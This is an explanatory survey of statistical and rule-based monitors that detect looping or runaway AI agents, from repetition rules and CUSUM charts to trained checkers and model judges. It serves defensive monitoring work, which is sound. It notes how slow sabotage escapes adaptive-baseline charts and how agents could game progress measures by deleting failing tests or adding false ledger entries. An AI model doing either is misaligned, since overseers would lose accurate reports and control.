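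Preventing repeated calls is a better test of whether they cause failure. Chen and colleagues added a blocker that refused any call the agent had already made and returned the earlier result with a warning. The success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.3%, but the agent still proposed a repeated call in 71% of tasks, about as often as before, and each proposal used up a turn. The experiment therefore does not rule out that loops cause failure by wasting turns. It also shows that a refusal may do little to change the agent's behaviour. A developer's report, *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, describes the same problem in a shopping application, where the model kept sending an identical call after the tool had explicitly refused duplicates. OpenRouter's *doom loop detection* warns that a model can retry for ever if the harness blocks its calls but never stops the run.

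Chen and colleagues also tried intervening when a detector found the agent stuck. Ending the run cut the average run from 15.0 steps to 13.1, but success fell from 25.1% to 21.7%, so some of the halted runs would have recovered. Reminding the model barely changed the number of steps. Reminders worked better in *RADAgent* (2026), which describes an agent that runs genetic-sequencing software. In that study, 12 of 14 reminders ended the loop. The agent's usual fault was to repeat a call instead of declaring the task complete, and the reminder made it write its summary, which is easier than finding a new approach to an unsolved problem.

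### Training an agent on its own loops

The study's training method, DeLoop, uses the repetition rule to collect examples, so nobody has to label which runs succeeded. When an agent repeats a call and later does something new, the repeated call becomes the rejected action and the first different, non-looping action becomes the preferred one. In the server example, the agent learns to prefer marking the server over searching again. Direct preference optimisation, a standard technique, then makes the preferred action more probable relative to the rejected one.

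Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 such pairs. Its loop rate in the summarised setting fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, and the average run shrank from 15.0 steps to 4.7. Training only on the preferred actions left the rate at 37.7%, so the agent needed the contrast with the rejected ones. Shorter runs have fewer chances to loop, but that doesn't explain the whole drop, because the rate also fell from 33% to 13% among runs of 6 to 10 steps.

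Success rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. If loops alone had caused the 17-point gap in failure between looping and loop-free runs, removing them from half of all runs should have raised success by almost 9 points. Larger models improved more. Qwen3-32B rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and Qwen3-14B rose from 45.1% to 52.3% when it trained on its own loops. When Qwen3-14B trained on the smaller model's loops instead, it looped in fewer runs (9.3% against 12.3%), but its success fell slightly below the original 45.1%, to 44.3%. Something in the larger model's own examples therefore helped in addition to removing loops.

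A low loop rate can also mean that an agent gives up too early to repeat itself. When trained with a higher learning rate, Qwen3-8B looped in only 0.7% of runs, but it averaged 1.6 steps per task and solved only 19.3% of tasks. The clear benefit of the standard training was that the 8B model solved about as many tasks in a third of the steps.

### The two ledger runs under a repetition rule

Suppose a rule stops the agent when the same call and reply occur three times within 20 calls. In run A, the agent reads the record at calls 21, 23 and 25, so the rule fires at call 25, four calls after the loop began. The agent has wasted five calls, or $0.25, compared with 80 calls, or $4, under the ceiling of 100 calls.

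| Rule | First alarm in run A |
|---|---|
| Any earlier call and reply repeated, as Chen and colleagues define a loop | Call 23 |
| Same call three times in the last 20, from Bui | Call 25 |
| Two tools alternating for four cycles, from *Module loop_detector* | Call 28 |
| Two action-and-result pairs alternating for six cycles, from OpenHands | Call 32, if the stated thoughts also match |
| Same call more than five times in 10 steps, from *loop_detection.go* | Never |
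| Same call five times in a row, from koda_core | Never |

The three-in-20 rule never fires in run B, because every write corrects a different entry and, even if the agent repeats the same search call each round, the reply lists new discrepancies. If the signature left out the reply, those repeated searches would raise an alarm in round 3, while the run was still healthy. Each early round would consist of one search and two writes, so the third search would come at call 7. Ordinary healthy runs would set off the same alarm.

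A similarity measure does no better, because corrections resemble one another just as closely in a healthy run as in a runaway one. The two differ in how many corrections the agent makes per round, which a repetition detector does not count.

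## Statistical monitoring of the run as a process

To catch run B, a monitor can count the writes in each round and judge when the count has left the healthy range. Factories have dealt with a similar problem for about a century. A machine never fills two bottles exactly alike, so an inspector has to tell ordinary variation from a fault. Statistical process monitoring records how a process varies when it works well, and raises an alarm when new measurements no longer fit that record. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for monitoring deployed language models this way. The monitor reduces each interaction to a score and looks for a change in the scores over time, instead of judging each answer separately.

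### Shewhart's limits

The simplest control chart comes from the statistician Walter Shewhart. In Phase I, the operator collects data from healthy operation and calculates the mean, μ₀, and the standard deviation, σ. In Phase II, the monitor checks whether each new value falls between μ₀ − 3σ and μ₀ + 3σ.

Healthy runs of the ledger agent average 2 writes per round with a standard deviation of 1, so an upper limit three standard deviations above the mean is 5. Run B makes 3 writes in round 6 and 5 in round 7, which reaches the limit but doesn't exceed it. The 7 writes in round 8 set off the alarm after 15 runaway writes, whereas the ceiling of 100 writes allowed 90 runaway writes.

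A Shewhart chart tests each value separately, so it can miss a small, lasting change. Suppose the agent's corrections create only a few new discrepancies, and its writes settle at 3 per round instead of growing. The count stays below the limit of 5 and the chart never raises an alarm, even though the agent makes one unnecessary write per round for as long as it runs.

### Adding up small deviations

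An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) gives the monitor some memory of earlier rounds. After round t, with xₜ writes, the monitor calculates

zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. JMP's *Statistical Details for the EWMA Control Chart Platform*, the documentation of a statistics program, starts the average at the target value, which is 2 here. Averaging smooths out chance variation, so the limit can be tighter than Shewhart's. The usual long-run upper limit is μ₀ + 3σ√(λ ÷ (2 − λ)), or 2.69 when λ is 0.1.

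Parakulum and Li (2025) explain in *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Simultaneous Monitoring of Mean and Variance* that small values of λ are better for detecting small shifts and large values for detecting large ones. With λ at 0.1, the steady 3 writes per round set off an alarm in the 12th round. With λ at 0.2, the limit is 3, and the average approaches it but never crosses it.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the deviations instead of averaging them:

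Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ₀ − K)

The sum starts at 0, and the monitor raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold H. The allowance K is half the smallest shift that the operator needs to detect quickly, and H controls the number of false alarms (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026, *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*). To detect a rise from 2 writes to 3, K should be 0.5. The allowance makes the sum fall in ordinary rounds, but the sum cannot go below 0, so a long healthy stretch does not delay a later alarm.

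With H at 5, run B gives these results:

| Round | Writes (Shewhart limit 5) | EWMA, λ = 0.1 (limit 2.69) | CUSUM (threshold 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 2.10 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 5 | 2.39 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 7 | 2.85 | 7.5 |

All three charts fire in round 8, because the writes grow so fast that memory of earlier rounds gives no advantage. None of them uses the acceleration of the writes, which could itself be a signal. At a steady 3 writes per round, CUSUM gains 0.5 each round, reaches 5 after ten rounds and exceeds it in the 11th.

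Run A is harder to chart because it never completes another round, so a chart with one reading per round would receive no more data. A healthy round of one search and two writes takes three calls, so the monitor could count the writes in every three calls instead. In the loop this count is always 0, which a Shewhart chart cannot detect because its lower limit is −1. A CUSUM for decreases, which adds μ₀ − xₜ − K each time, gains 1.5 per reading and passes the alarm threshold of 5 at the fourth reading, on call 32. The rule that looks for three matching calls fires seven calls earlier. This CUSUM would also raise an alarm on a healthy agent that read a dozen records before writing anything.

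### Average run length

Healthy variation will eventually cross almost any useful limit. Engineers measure how often this happens by the average run length, which is the average number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. ("Run" here means a series of observations, not an agent's run.) SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, from a vendor of statistics software, gives the standard calculation. If the data follow a normal distribution, each observation has a 0.27% chance of falling outside the three-sigma limits, so a false alarm occurs about once every 370 observations, or once every 741 if only the upper limit is used. The wait for any one false alarm can differ widely from the average. In SigmaXL's simulation of a CUSUM chart, half the false alarms came within 255 observations.

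The same measure gives a fairer comparison of charts, because real counts vary from round to round. If the writes average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, about 2.3% of rounds exceed 5, so a Shewhart chart takes about 44 rounds on average to detect the shift. CUSUM takes about 10 on average, according to a standard approximation. It also raises fewer false alarms, about one in 940 healthy rounds.

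These figures depend on the normal distribution, which counts of writes don't follow. Counts from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2, for example, would cross their three-sigma upper limit about once in 221 rounds instead of once in 741. An operator should therefore check the false alarm rate on records of healthy runs.

An average run length is also a poor guide to the risk of a false alarm during a long run. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the measure to false statements in a model's text, equates an average run length of 100 with a false alarm rate of 1% per step. At that rate, the chance of a false alarm is about 10% in a healthy run of 10 steps and about 63% in one of 100 steps. An operator who halts a run at every alarm would therefore stop most healthy runs of 100 steps or more. To avoid this, the monitor has to limit the chance of a false alarm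 over the whole run.

### Tests that allow a check after every step

An ordinary significance test controls the false alarm rate for one look at a fixed amount of data. As *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) explains, it loses this guarantee when the analyst decides when to stop based on the data so far. Twenty independent checks at the 5% level have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Checks on the same run share data, so the chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

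A sequential test accounts for repeated checks. Suppose 20% of healthy rounds and 80% of runaway rounds contain more than 2 writes. A round with more than 2 writes is then four times as likely in a runaway run as in a healthy one, and any other round is a quarter as likely. If rounds are independent, the monitor can start at 1 and multiply by 4 after each round with more than 2 writes and by ¼ after any other round. The product is the likelihood ratio, which measures the evidence that the run is runaway rather than healthy.

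In a healthy run, this ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, because the average multiplier is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × ¼ = 1. A gambler who starts with $1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the chance were higher, stopping at $20 would give him more than $1 on average, and the game would not be fair. This bound is Ville's inequality, which *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) contrasts with Markov's inequality because it covers the whole run rather than a single moment. A monitor that fires when the ratio reaches 20 can therefore check after every step and still raise a false alarm in at most 5% of healthy runs, however long they last.

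The argument works for any quantity that never falls below 0 and whose average in healthy runs is at most 1 at whatever step the monitor stops. Statisticians call such a quantity an e-process. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) checked the guarantee on 8,000 simulated streams of 500 tasks each, in which the hypothesis under test was true. Across six settings of the test, the e-process reached the 5% alarm level in at most 4.71% of the streams. The study warns against recalculating the verdict from the current value, which can fall back below the alarm level after crossing it, so the monitor has to record the first crossing.

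This test is slow to detect a run that starts healthy and becomes a runaway, because it compares a run that was healthy throughout with one that was a runaway from the start. In run B, the five healthy rounds reduce the ratio to about 0.001, and the next seven raise it only to 16. The alarm comes in round 13, by which time the agent has made more than 150 writes.

CUSUM is better suited to a change partway through a run. As Parakulum and Li explain, it adds up the logarithm of each round's likelihood ratio and keeps the sum from falling below 0, which is the same as keeping the cumulative ratio from falling below 1. With this floor, the cumulative ratio in run B reaches 4, 16 and 64 in rounds 6, 7 and 8, and the alarm comes in round 8.

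However, with the floor, the 5% limit on false alarms per run no longer holds. A result in *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) implies the weaker guarantee that, with a threshold of 20, a false alarm comes after at least 20 rounds on average. Raising the threshold to 370 would raise that minimum average to 370 rounds but delay the alarm in run B until round 10.

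Ville's inequality also applies only to the signal. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) uses an e-process to decide when a model should stop reasoning. The guarantee limits how often the e-process crosses its threshold when the signal has no systematic drift, but not how often stopping early produces a wrong answer.

### E-valuator

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies the likelihood ratio to agents. A second model, called a verifier, scores the run after each action. The method compares how likely the scores so far would be in a run that will fail and in one that will succeed.

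Nobody knows these two probabilities exactly, so E-valuator estimates their ratio from past runs with known outcomes. For each step number, it trains a simple classifier to estimate g, the chance of success given the scores so far. If π is the share of past runs that succeeded, the estimated ratio is

M = (1 − g) ÷ g × π ÷ (1 − π)

If 60% of past runs succeeded and the classifier gives the current run a 20% chance, the ratio is 4 × 1.5 = 6.

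An estimated ratio may not be a martingale, so Ville's threshold is no longer guaranteed to limit false alarms. E-valuator instead sets its threshold using a separate set of successful runs. It records the highest ratio each run reached and chooses a threshold that few of them exceeded, with a margin for the small sample. An alarm at any step means the run's highest ratio exceeded the threshold, so comparing that one value with the threshold covers the entire run. The method allows steps to depend on one another and runs to differ in length.

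E-valuator guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration runs, at most a share α of successful runs will ever set off an alarm. This requires at least ln δ ÷ ln(1 − α) successful calibration runs. For an overall false alarm limit of 5%, divided between α and δ as in the experiments, the minimum is 116. With fewer, E-valuator sets an infinite threshold and never raises an alarm.

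Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of mathematics and general-knowledge questions, using two tool-calling agents and Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step. E-valuator kept false alarms within the chosen limit on all six. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, a limit of 40% gave these results:

| Method | Failing runs caught | Successful runs flagged |
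|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score | 84% | 60% |
| Estimated ratio with a variant of Ville's threshold | 84% | 41% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |
| Raw score with a calibrated threshold | 36% | 12% |

E-valuator caught more failures than the only other method that stayed within the limit. But few operators could accept a monitor that halts 31% of successful runs. On MATH, a set of competition problems, E-valuator with a 30% limit halted failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the other methods.

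The token savings are less impressive. On MATH, E-valuator reduced token use to 84% of the original, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. Cancelling a random 16% of the tasks before they began would have saved as much and left accuracy at about 48%. Sadhuka and colleagues report a more useful best result on one dataset, where the agent kept 90% of its original accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

All these failures are wrong answers. Runaway runs pose a further difficulty because they may be longer than any of the past runs available. E-valuator needs a classifier for each step number, so it needs past runs at least as long as the one it is monitoring.

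### A single threshold as a rival

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec et al., 2026) describes a simpler method that needs no classifiers. It raises an alarm as soon as the verifier's score falls below a threshold that is the same at every step. The paper gives two ways to choose this threshold. The first keeps the false alarm rate within the limit on average over possible calibration sets. With 99 healthy calibration runs and a limit of 5%, the operator picks the highest threshold that flags no more than 4 of them, because (4 + 1) ÷ (99 + 1) is 5%. The second is stricter and keeps the rate within the limit with high probability.

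Schirmer and colleagues compared two single thresholds with two versions of E-valuator, one using Ville's threshold and the other a calibrated threshold. All four methods received the same scores for solutions that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B wrote to MATH problems. Claude solved 90% of the problems and Mistral solved 26%. At low false alarm limits, E-valuator with Ville's threshold caught the most errors, but on Mistral's solutions its false alarm rate exceeded the 5% and 10% limits. The calibrated E-valuator and the stricter single threshold caught about the same share of errors. The single thresholds raised alarms about halfway through a solution, much earlier than either version of E-valuator.

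That advantage may come partly from how delay is measured. Each monitor's delay is averaged only over the errors it caught, so a monitor that misses difficult cases can appear faster. Even so, the comparison gives little reason to choose the more complicated method for short runs. The single threshold also doesn't require coverage of every step number, so it is easier to use on runs of unusual length.

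The quality of the signal mattered more than the choice of test. Schirmer and colleagues tried replacing the verifier's score with the probabilities that Mistral gave to its own words, which took almost no extra computation to collect. At a false alarm limit of about 30%, the monitors caught around half the errors with this signal and over 90% with the verifier. Similarly, the monitors caught nearly all harmful text when the verifier had been trained for that dataset, but less than 80% in a set of conversations the verifier had not been trained for.

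Schirmer and colleagues' method can also set the threshold to limit misses, though this causes more false alarms. An operator may prefer this for an agent that could delete data, since a missed runaway would do much more harm than an interrupted task.

### Limits that follow the agent

The charts described so far compare new data with a fixed record of healthy behaviour. Some software instead computes its baseline from the data it monitors. Franck and colleagues note that detectors of "concept drift", a change in the data that a model receives, most often use the average of the current and all past observations as μ₀.

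Setting the CUSUM baseline μ₀ to the run's average so far can hide a slow runaway. For example, an agent might make 2 writes in each of its first five rounds and 3 in every later one. With μ₀ fixed at 2, CUSUM fires in the 11th of the later rounds. With the running average, μ₀ rises towards 3, and the sum peaks at about 0.73 before falling back to 0, so CUSUM never fires.

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, study this problem in groups of agents that learn from one another. They first reduce the group's behaviour to one number for each point in time:

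1. They ask every agent the same questions, and a model converts each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar answers.
2. They measure how far apart the answers are, both between agents and between different times for the same agent.
3. They place every agent at every time on a line that preserves these distances as closely as possible.
4. They compare the whole group's positions at each pair of times and repeat the procedure, which leaves a single value for the group at each time.

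They then put this value on a Shewhart chart. In the main simulation, five agents exchanged answers to 50 questions, 10 of which had answers that changed over time. With limits computed from steps 100 to 300, the chart later raised repeated alarms, although the agents were only learning the new answers. With adaptive limits computed from the most recent 200 steps, the values stayed mostly within range.

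Adaptive limits also made gradual sabotage harder to detect. Starting at step 400, one agent replied with a fixed phrase in a growing share of its answers, up to 75%. The chart clearly detected the change when the share reached that level within 10 steps. When the increase was spread over 800 steps, the limits shifted along with it and the chart raised few alarms, while the other agents' accuracy slowly fell.

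A permanent shift is visible only while the window still contains data from before it. After 200 steps, the shifted behaviour fills the window, and the alarm rate returns to the ordinary false alarm rate. A gradual rise may never stand out. If the ledger agent's average number of writes per round grew by 0.01 each round, it would rise from 2 to 12 in 1,000 rounds, yet each round would average only about 1 write more than the previous 200.

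Helm and colleagues show that CUSUM also misses a slow change if its reference comes from recent data, because the reference shifts with the change. With a fixed reference, they show, it counts legitimate learning as evidence of a fault. They conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate all genuine learning and catch every slow attacker.

The simulations are limited evidence. The chart pooled data from all time points, so it could not have run live in that form, and the repeated trials replaced the language model with a simpler function. The proofs also assume that healthy values are independent, which was not true even for the simulated agents. But a moving baseline inherently absorbs slow change, and this would affect an accidental escalation as much as a deliberate one. For a single run of the ledger agent, a fixed baseline from earlier runs is safer, since the agent has little legitimate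 reason to change its behaviour during one task.

### Falling entropy before a loop

A process can also go wrong by becoming too regular. Parakulum and Li give the example of a heartbeat, where reduced variability can indicate disease. Duan, Shieh and colleagues, in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, look for a similar sign in agents that work through the command line. The note is a blog post and has not been peer-reviewed.

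The signal is action entropy, which measures how unpredictable the agent's next action is. If the possible actions have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. Four equally likely actions give 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is only 0.24 bits. Duan and colleagues estimate action entropy from the probabilities the model assigns to each token. They found that it left its usual range tens to hundreds of turns before repetition began.

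Their monitor uses the Mann–Whitney U test to compare a window of recent entropies with a baseline from runs without loops. Like AUROC, the test compares every value in one group with every value in the other. Suppose the recent values are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and the baseline values are 0.6, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5. The recent value is lower in 11 of the 12 pairs, compared with about 6 expected if nothing had changed. The test uses only the order of the values, so they need not follow a normal distribution. However, repeating it every turn increases the chance of a false alarm during a run, so an operator would need to set the alarm level using complete healthy runs.

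Duan and colleagues also tried two interventions. One raises the model's temperature, which makes its choices more random. The other replaces the agent's history with a summary.

| Model | Loop rate without intervention | With adaptive temperature | With summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Most loops remained in both models. Duan and colleagues prefer summarisation because it better preserves the accuracy of strong models, but Chen and colleagues found that summaries made a small model loop more often. A summary may help an agent fixed on a bad approach and harm one that needs to remember what it has tried.

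Other work partly supports the entropy signal. *TIDE* (2026) also found very low entropy during loops and attributes most loops to overconfidence. That finding concerns steps within a loop, where the next action is expected to be predictable, so it does not confirm that entropy gives early warning. In models that reason at length in text, *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found that a detector reading the model's internal state warned of loops more than 40 sentences, or 1,500 tokens, before the text began to repeat. Many operators cannot read a model's internal state, and some providers do not supply token probabilities either.

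Low entropy is also normal when an agent does routine work, such as reading a long list page by page. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets a suitable standard for such signals. It counts a signal as an early warning only if the alarm comes before accuracy falls, the false alarm rate stays within its limit, and both results hold across models. In run A, a warning that needed even 20 turns would have to start with the agent's first call.

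### Dependent steps and unlike tasks

Each step an agent takes depends on earlier ones, because the model reads its own history before it acts. One large batch of old errors could keep the ledger agent's writes high for several rounds, and a CUSUM would treat each round as separate evidence. Standard run-length tables don't allow for this. Those in SAS's *EWMACHART Statement*, for example, assume independent observations from a single distribution. Xie accepts that users, tools and model updates make such assumptions hard to defend, but sees this as a reason to use methods for dependent data instead of abandoning statistical guarantees.

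The most practical way to handle dependence between steps is to calibrate on whole runs. An operator can calculate the CUSUM for each of 100 healthy runs, record the highest value in each, and choose a threshold that no more than 5 of those values exceed. These values already reflect any dependence between steps. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* sets its detectors' thresholds in much this way, using only streams in which nothing changed. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) also calibrates on full trajectories, and shows that calibrating on final answers alone can miss risks that arise earlier in the run.

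Whole-run calibration still works only if new runs resemble the old ones. Seven writes in a round may be alarming in a small ledger but normal at the end of the financial year. Monitoring surgeons' results has the same problem, because some patients are much sicker than others. Franck and colleagues describe a risk-adjusted CUSUM from 2000 that accounts for each patient's condition. A ledger monitor could likewise subtract the number of writes expected for a ledger of that size and type, instead of always subtracting 2.

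*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) builds a model of healthy runs and applies CUSUM to how surprising each of several signals is under that model. Surprise is usually measured as the negative logarithm of an event's probability, so an event with a 50% chance scores 1 bit and one with a 1% chance scores 6.6 bits. This puts signals such as the number of writes and the length of a reply on a common scale.

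Keeping a separate baseline for each type of task requires more data. If each baseline needs 116 successful runs, 20 types of task would require 2,320. A new version of the model could also make the old records unreliable. An agent that reconciles the same accounts every night would collect 116 runs in about four months, if every run succeeded. A coding agent that starts a different project each day may never collect enough comparable runs.

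## Judging whether the run is making progress

When a coding agent starts a new project, there are no comparable runs to judge it against, but a person can still check whether the project is nearer to completion than it was an hour ago. A monitor can try to do the same by tracking a progress measure, which is a quantity that should move towards a known end as the task advances. The argument for this approach is that operators care about progress, and activity and repetition are only indirect signs of it. An agent can be busy without achieving anything, and Chen and colleagues found that about half of a strong model's looping runs went on to solve the task.

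### Ranking functions

Programmers have long used such a quantity to prove that a loop ends, a method Alan Turing described in 1949. They look for a ranking function, which assigns a whole number to every state the program can be in. If the number falls with every pass through the loop and can never go below 0, the loop must end. The starting value also limits the number of passes.

Suppose an ordinary program works through a queue of large and small ledger items. Each pass either splits a large item into two small ones or closes a small one. If L is the number of large items and S the number of small ones, then 3L + S is a ranking function. A split subtracts 3 and adds 2, and a closure subtracts 1, so every pass lowers 3L + S by exactly 1. A queue of two large items and one small one starts at 7 and is empty after seven passes. The total number of items is not a ranking function, because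 a split raises it by 1.

This proof covers every possible run in advance. Most agents don't allow such a proof, because nobody can prove which action a model will choose next. The tax system in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) comes close to an exception. Its models carry out the subtasks, but ordinary code assigns them from a fixed list and allows a fixed number of retries for each. Every attempt either completes a subtask or uses up one of its tries, so 8 subtasks with 2 retries each, for example, allow at most 24 attempts. The code tracks progress without any extra model calls. If the models could add subtasks to the list, the number of attempts would no longer have a guaranteed limit.

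When the list can change during the run, nobody can prove that the run will end, but a harness can make sure it does. For example, the harness can count the open discrepancies in a ledger after every call and stop the agent after k calls in a row without a new low. A count that starts at V can reach a new low at most V times, so the agent finishes or is stopped within k × V calls. With 40 discrepancies and k set to 10, the limit is 400 calls. Unlike a fixed ceiling, this limit grows with the task, and the harness stops an agent that makes no progress for 10 calls instead of letting it run to call 400.

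The rule has to require a new low, since a count that only has to fall occasionally could rise and fall forever. A similar problem arises with several measures. If a harness lets a coding agent continue whenever either its failing tests or its style warnings have decreased, the agent could go from 3 failures and 5 warnings to 2 and 6, then back to 3 and 5, and improve one figure in every round without end. The harness can avoid this by comparing each state with all the earlier ones, because after two rounds neither figure is lower than it was at the start. Research on program termination supports this stricter test by showing that a loop must end if, between every earlier point and every later one, at least one of a fixed set of such measures has fallen.

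### Rough measures for real tasks

Few agent tasks come with a number that has to fall. Operators use rough substitutes, and each can mislead in both directions.

| Measure | Healthy work that stalls or worsens it | Useless work that improves it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | Rewriting a module breaks tests until the last piece is in place | The agent deletes the failing tests |
| Items left on a list | The agent discovers further problems that need fixing | The agent ticks off items without doing them |
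| Open discrepancies in a ledger | Correcting one account exposes an old mistake in another | The agent adds false entries to make the totals agree |
| Files or records changed | The agent reads and plans before it edits | The agent makes an edit and then reverses it |

*RegoMender* (2026) uses a rough measure of this kind to repair code in Rego, a language for writing policy rules. Its harness records a signature of the current error. If the signature stays the same for five rounds, the harness restores the code saved before the stall. The developers chose the five-round threshold from practical experience. The rule would discard a sound repair that needed six rounds to change the error, and it would never trigger for an agent that cycled through different errors.

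A harness can allow for this uncertainty by limiting what a rough measure of progress can trigger. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a system for long scientific tasks that takes a fingerprint of the project's files and shared notes. A turn makes a "durable change" if the fingerprint changes, regardless of how much the agent writes about its work. After 15 turns in a row without a durable change, the harness issues a notice but lets the run continue. It stops the run only after six turns that change nothing and also repeat the previous response exactly.

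The detector in *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) also works from recorded facts. It looks for a command that fails repeatedly, an error that keeps returning, or an agent that rereads the same material without making an edit. These checks use no model calls, so they take almost no compute. They can detect that a file changed, but a monitor has to read the content to judge whether the change was useful.

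### Following the text with embeddings

One way to read content automatically is to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, applies this to loops in which a model repeatedly rewrites its own last output. Tacheny compares each version with the previous one and with the original, using a similarity score that tracks human ratings.

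It then looks for clusters, which are stretches of the sequence in which each version has a similarity of at least 0.8 to the one before and none lies too far from the centre of the group. Up to two outliers in a row do not end a cluster. A sequence converges if it eventually stays in one cluster, oscillates if it keeps moving among a few, and diverges if it never settles.

Tacheny tried two prompts on an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, each starting from a sentence about music connecting people. The first prompt was to make the sentence slightly more fluent without changing its meaning. Over 50 rounds, each version's similarity to the previous one was between 0.82 and 0.95, and similarity to the original levelled off near 0.75. With the middle of three settings for cluster width, the sequence formed one cluster up to round 18 and another from round 21 to the end. The second prompt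 was to summarise the sentence and negate its main idea. Similarity to the previous version then swung mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, similarity to the original was mostly below 0.2, and no cluster formed at any setting.

The two prompts were opposites, so their different results are unsurprising. The experiment used one small model, one starting sentence and no tools, and neither sequence oscillated. The method's definition of a cluster also excludes the simplest oscillation, in which two dissimilar texts alternate. Each version differs from the last, so no cluster forms and the method treats the sequence as diverging.

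Convergence and divergence can both be normal. Successive drafts of a sentence should become more alike as it improves, and an agent exploring a new topic should produce varied text. Embeddings can show how much the text has changed, but not whether the changes have brought the agent closer to finishing its task. In run B, the corrections differ only in a few numbers, so their embeddings could suggest that the run is converging while the ledger gets worse.

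### TrajAD, a checker trained on faulty runs

A model can also learn to recognise faulty runs from examples. Labelled examples are scarce, so Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, manufactured them. They took 34,436 sound trajectories from an existing collection, which covers reasoning, mathematics, programming, web navigation and simulated physical tasks. They then altered a step in each to introduce one of three kinds of fault:

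- a mistake in reasoning, or a call to the wrong tool
- redundant steps, such as a loop from A to B and back to A
- carrying on when the task is impossible or already complete

For example, Liu and colleagues created runs that carry on too long by inserting a message that the task was complete and instructing the agent to ignore it. A language model then wrote the rest of each run so that it followed naturally from the fault. They had chosen which step to alter, so they knew where each fault began without labelling it by hand. They produced 31,742 faulty trajectories, each paired with its fault-free original. In a sample of 500, human reviewers agreed with the location of the fault 94.5% of the time.

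Liu and colleagues used these pairs to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as a checker called TrajAD. It reads the task and the trajectory, then outputs a verdict and the number of the first faulty step. A harness can call TrajAD at fixed intervals during a run. If TrajAD reports a fault at step 12, the harness halts the agent, restores the state after step 11 and lets the agent try again.

| Model | Faulty runs caught | Faults correctly located |
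|---|---|---|
| TrajAD | 82% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70% | 6% |
| Qwen3-4B, without the training | 69% | 6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 65% | 9% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 28% | 3% |

A location counts as correct only if the step number is exact and the description of the fault resembles the true one. Liu and colleagues added the second condition because models had scored about 71.5% on the step number alone, often by guessing. TrajAD's main advantage is in locating faults, but this ability transfers less well to new tasks than detecting them does. When Liu and colleagues left the simulated physical tasks out of the training, TrajAD detected faults in them almost as well as before, but the share it located correctly fell from 53% to 38%.

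Liu and colleagues conclude that general models fail to locate faults at any scale, but they tested none with more than 8 billion parameters. Half of their test runs were faulty, a far higher share than an operator would normally see. The artificial loops are also milder than runaway behaviour. The agent wastes a few steps and then completes the task, whereas run A never gets out of its loop.

### How a model judge works

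A general model can judge progress without special training if the harness gives it the right questions. In *Magentic-One* (2024), a model called the orchestrator directs four other agents, which browse the web, read files, write code and run it. The orchestrator keeps a list of facts, guesses and planned steps. In every round, it reads this list and the conversation so far, then answers five questions: whether the request is complete, whether the team is repeating itself, whether the work is moving forward, which agent should act next and what that agent should do.

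Each round with a loop or no progress adds 1 to a counter. When the counter exceeds 2, the orchestrator analyses what went wrong, rewrites the plan and starts again with the agents' memories cleared. The threshold gives the agents time to recover from small mistakes. Replanning does not stop the run, so if the new plans also fail, a separate limit on time or attempts has to end it. The VAT system is based on this design but uses ordinary code in place of the orchestrator's judgement, which was possible because its subtasks were known in advance.

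Magentic-One's judgement is cheap because the orchestrator has to read the conversation anyway to choose the next agent. A separate judge can cost much more. Suppose each step adds 500 tokens to the record, and the judge's provider charges $1 per million tokens. Over a run of 100 steps, the cost of the judge's reading depends on how much it reads and how often:

| What the judge reads | Tokens | Cost |
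|---|---|---|
| The whole run so far, after every step | 2,525,000 | $2.53 |
| The whole run so far, after every 10 steps | 275,000 | $0.28 |
| Only the last 10 steps, after every 10 steps | 50,000 | $0.05 |

If the agent's own calls cost $0.05 each, as in the ledger examples, the most thorough option adds 50% to the cost of a $5 run. Checking every 10 steps can delay an alarm by up to 9 steps, and a judge that reads only the last 10 steps can't detect a gradual change. Using a smaller model as the judge would also save money, but in *trajectory-judge* (2026) an 8-billion-parameter judge raised a false alarm on every clean run, while a 14-billion-parameter judge raised none.

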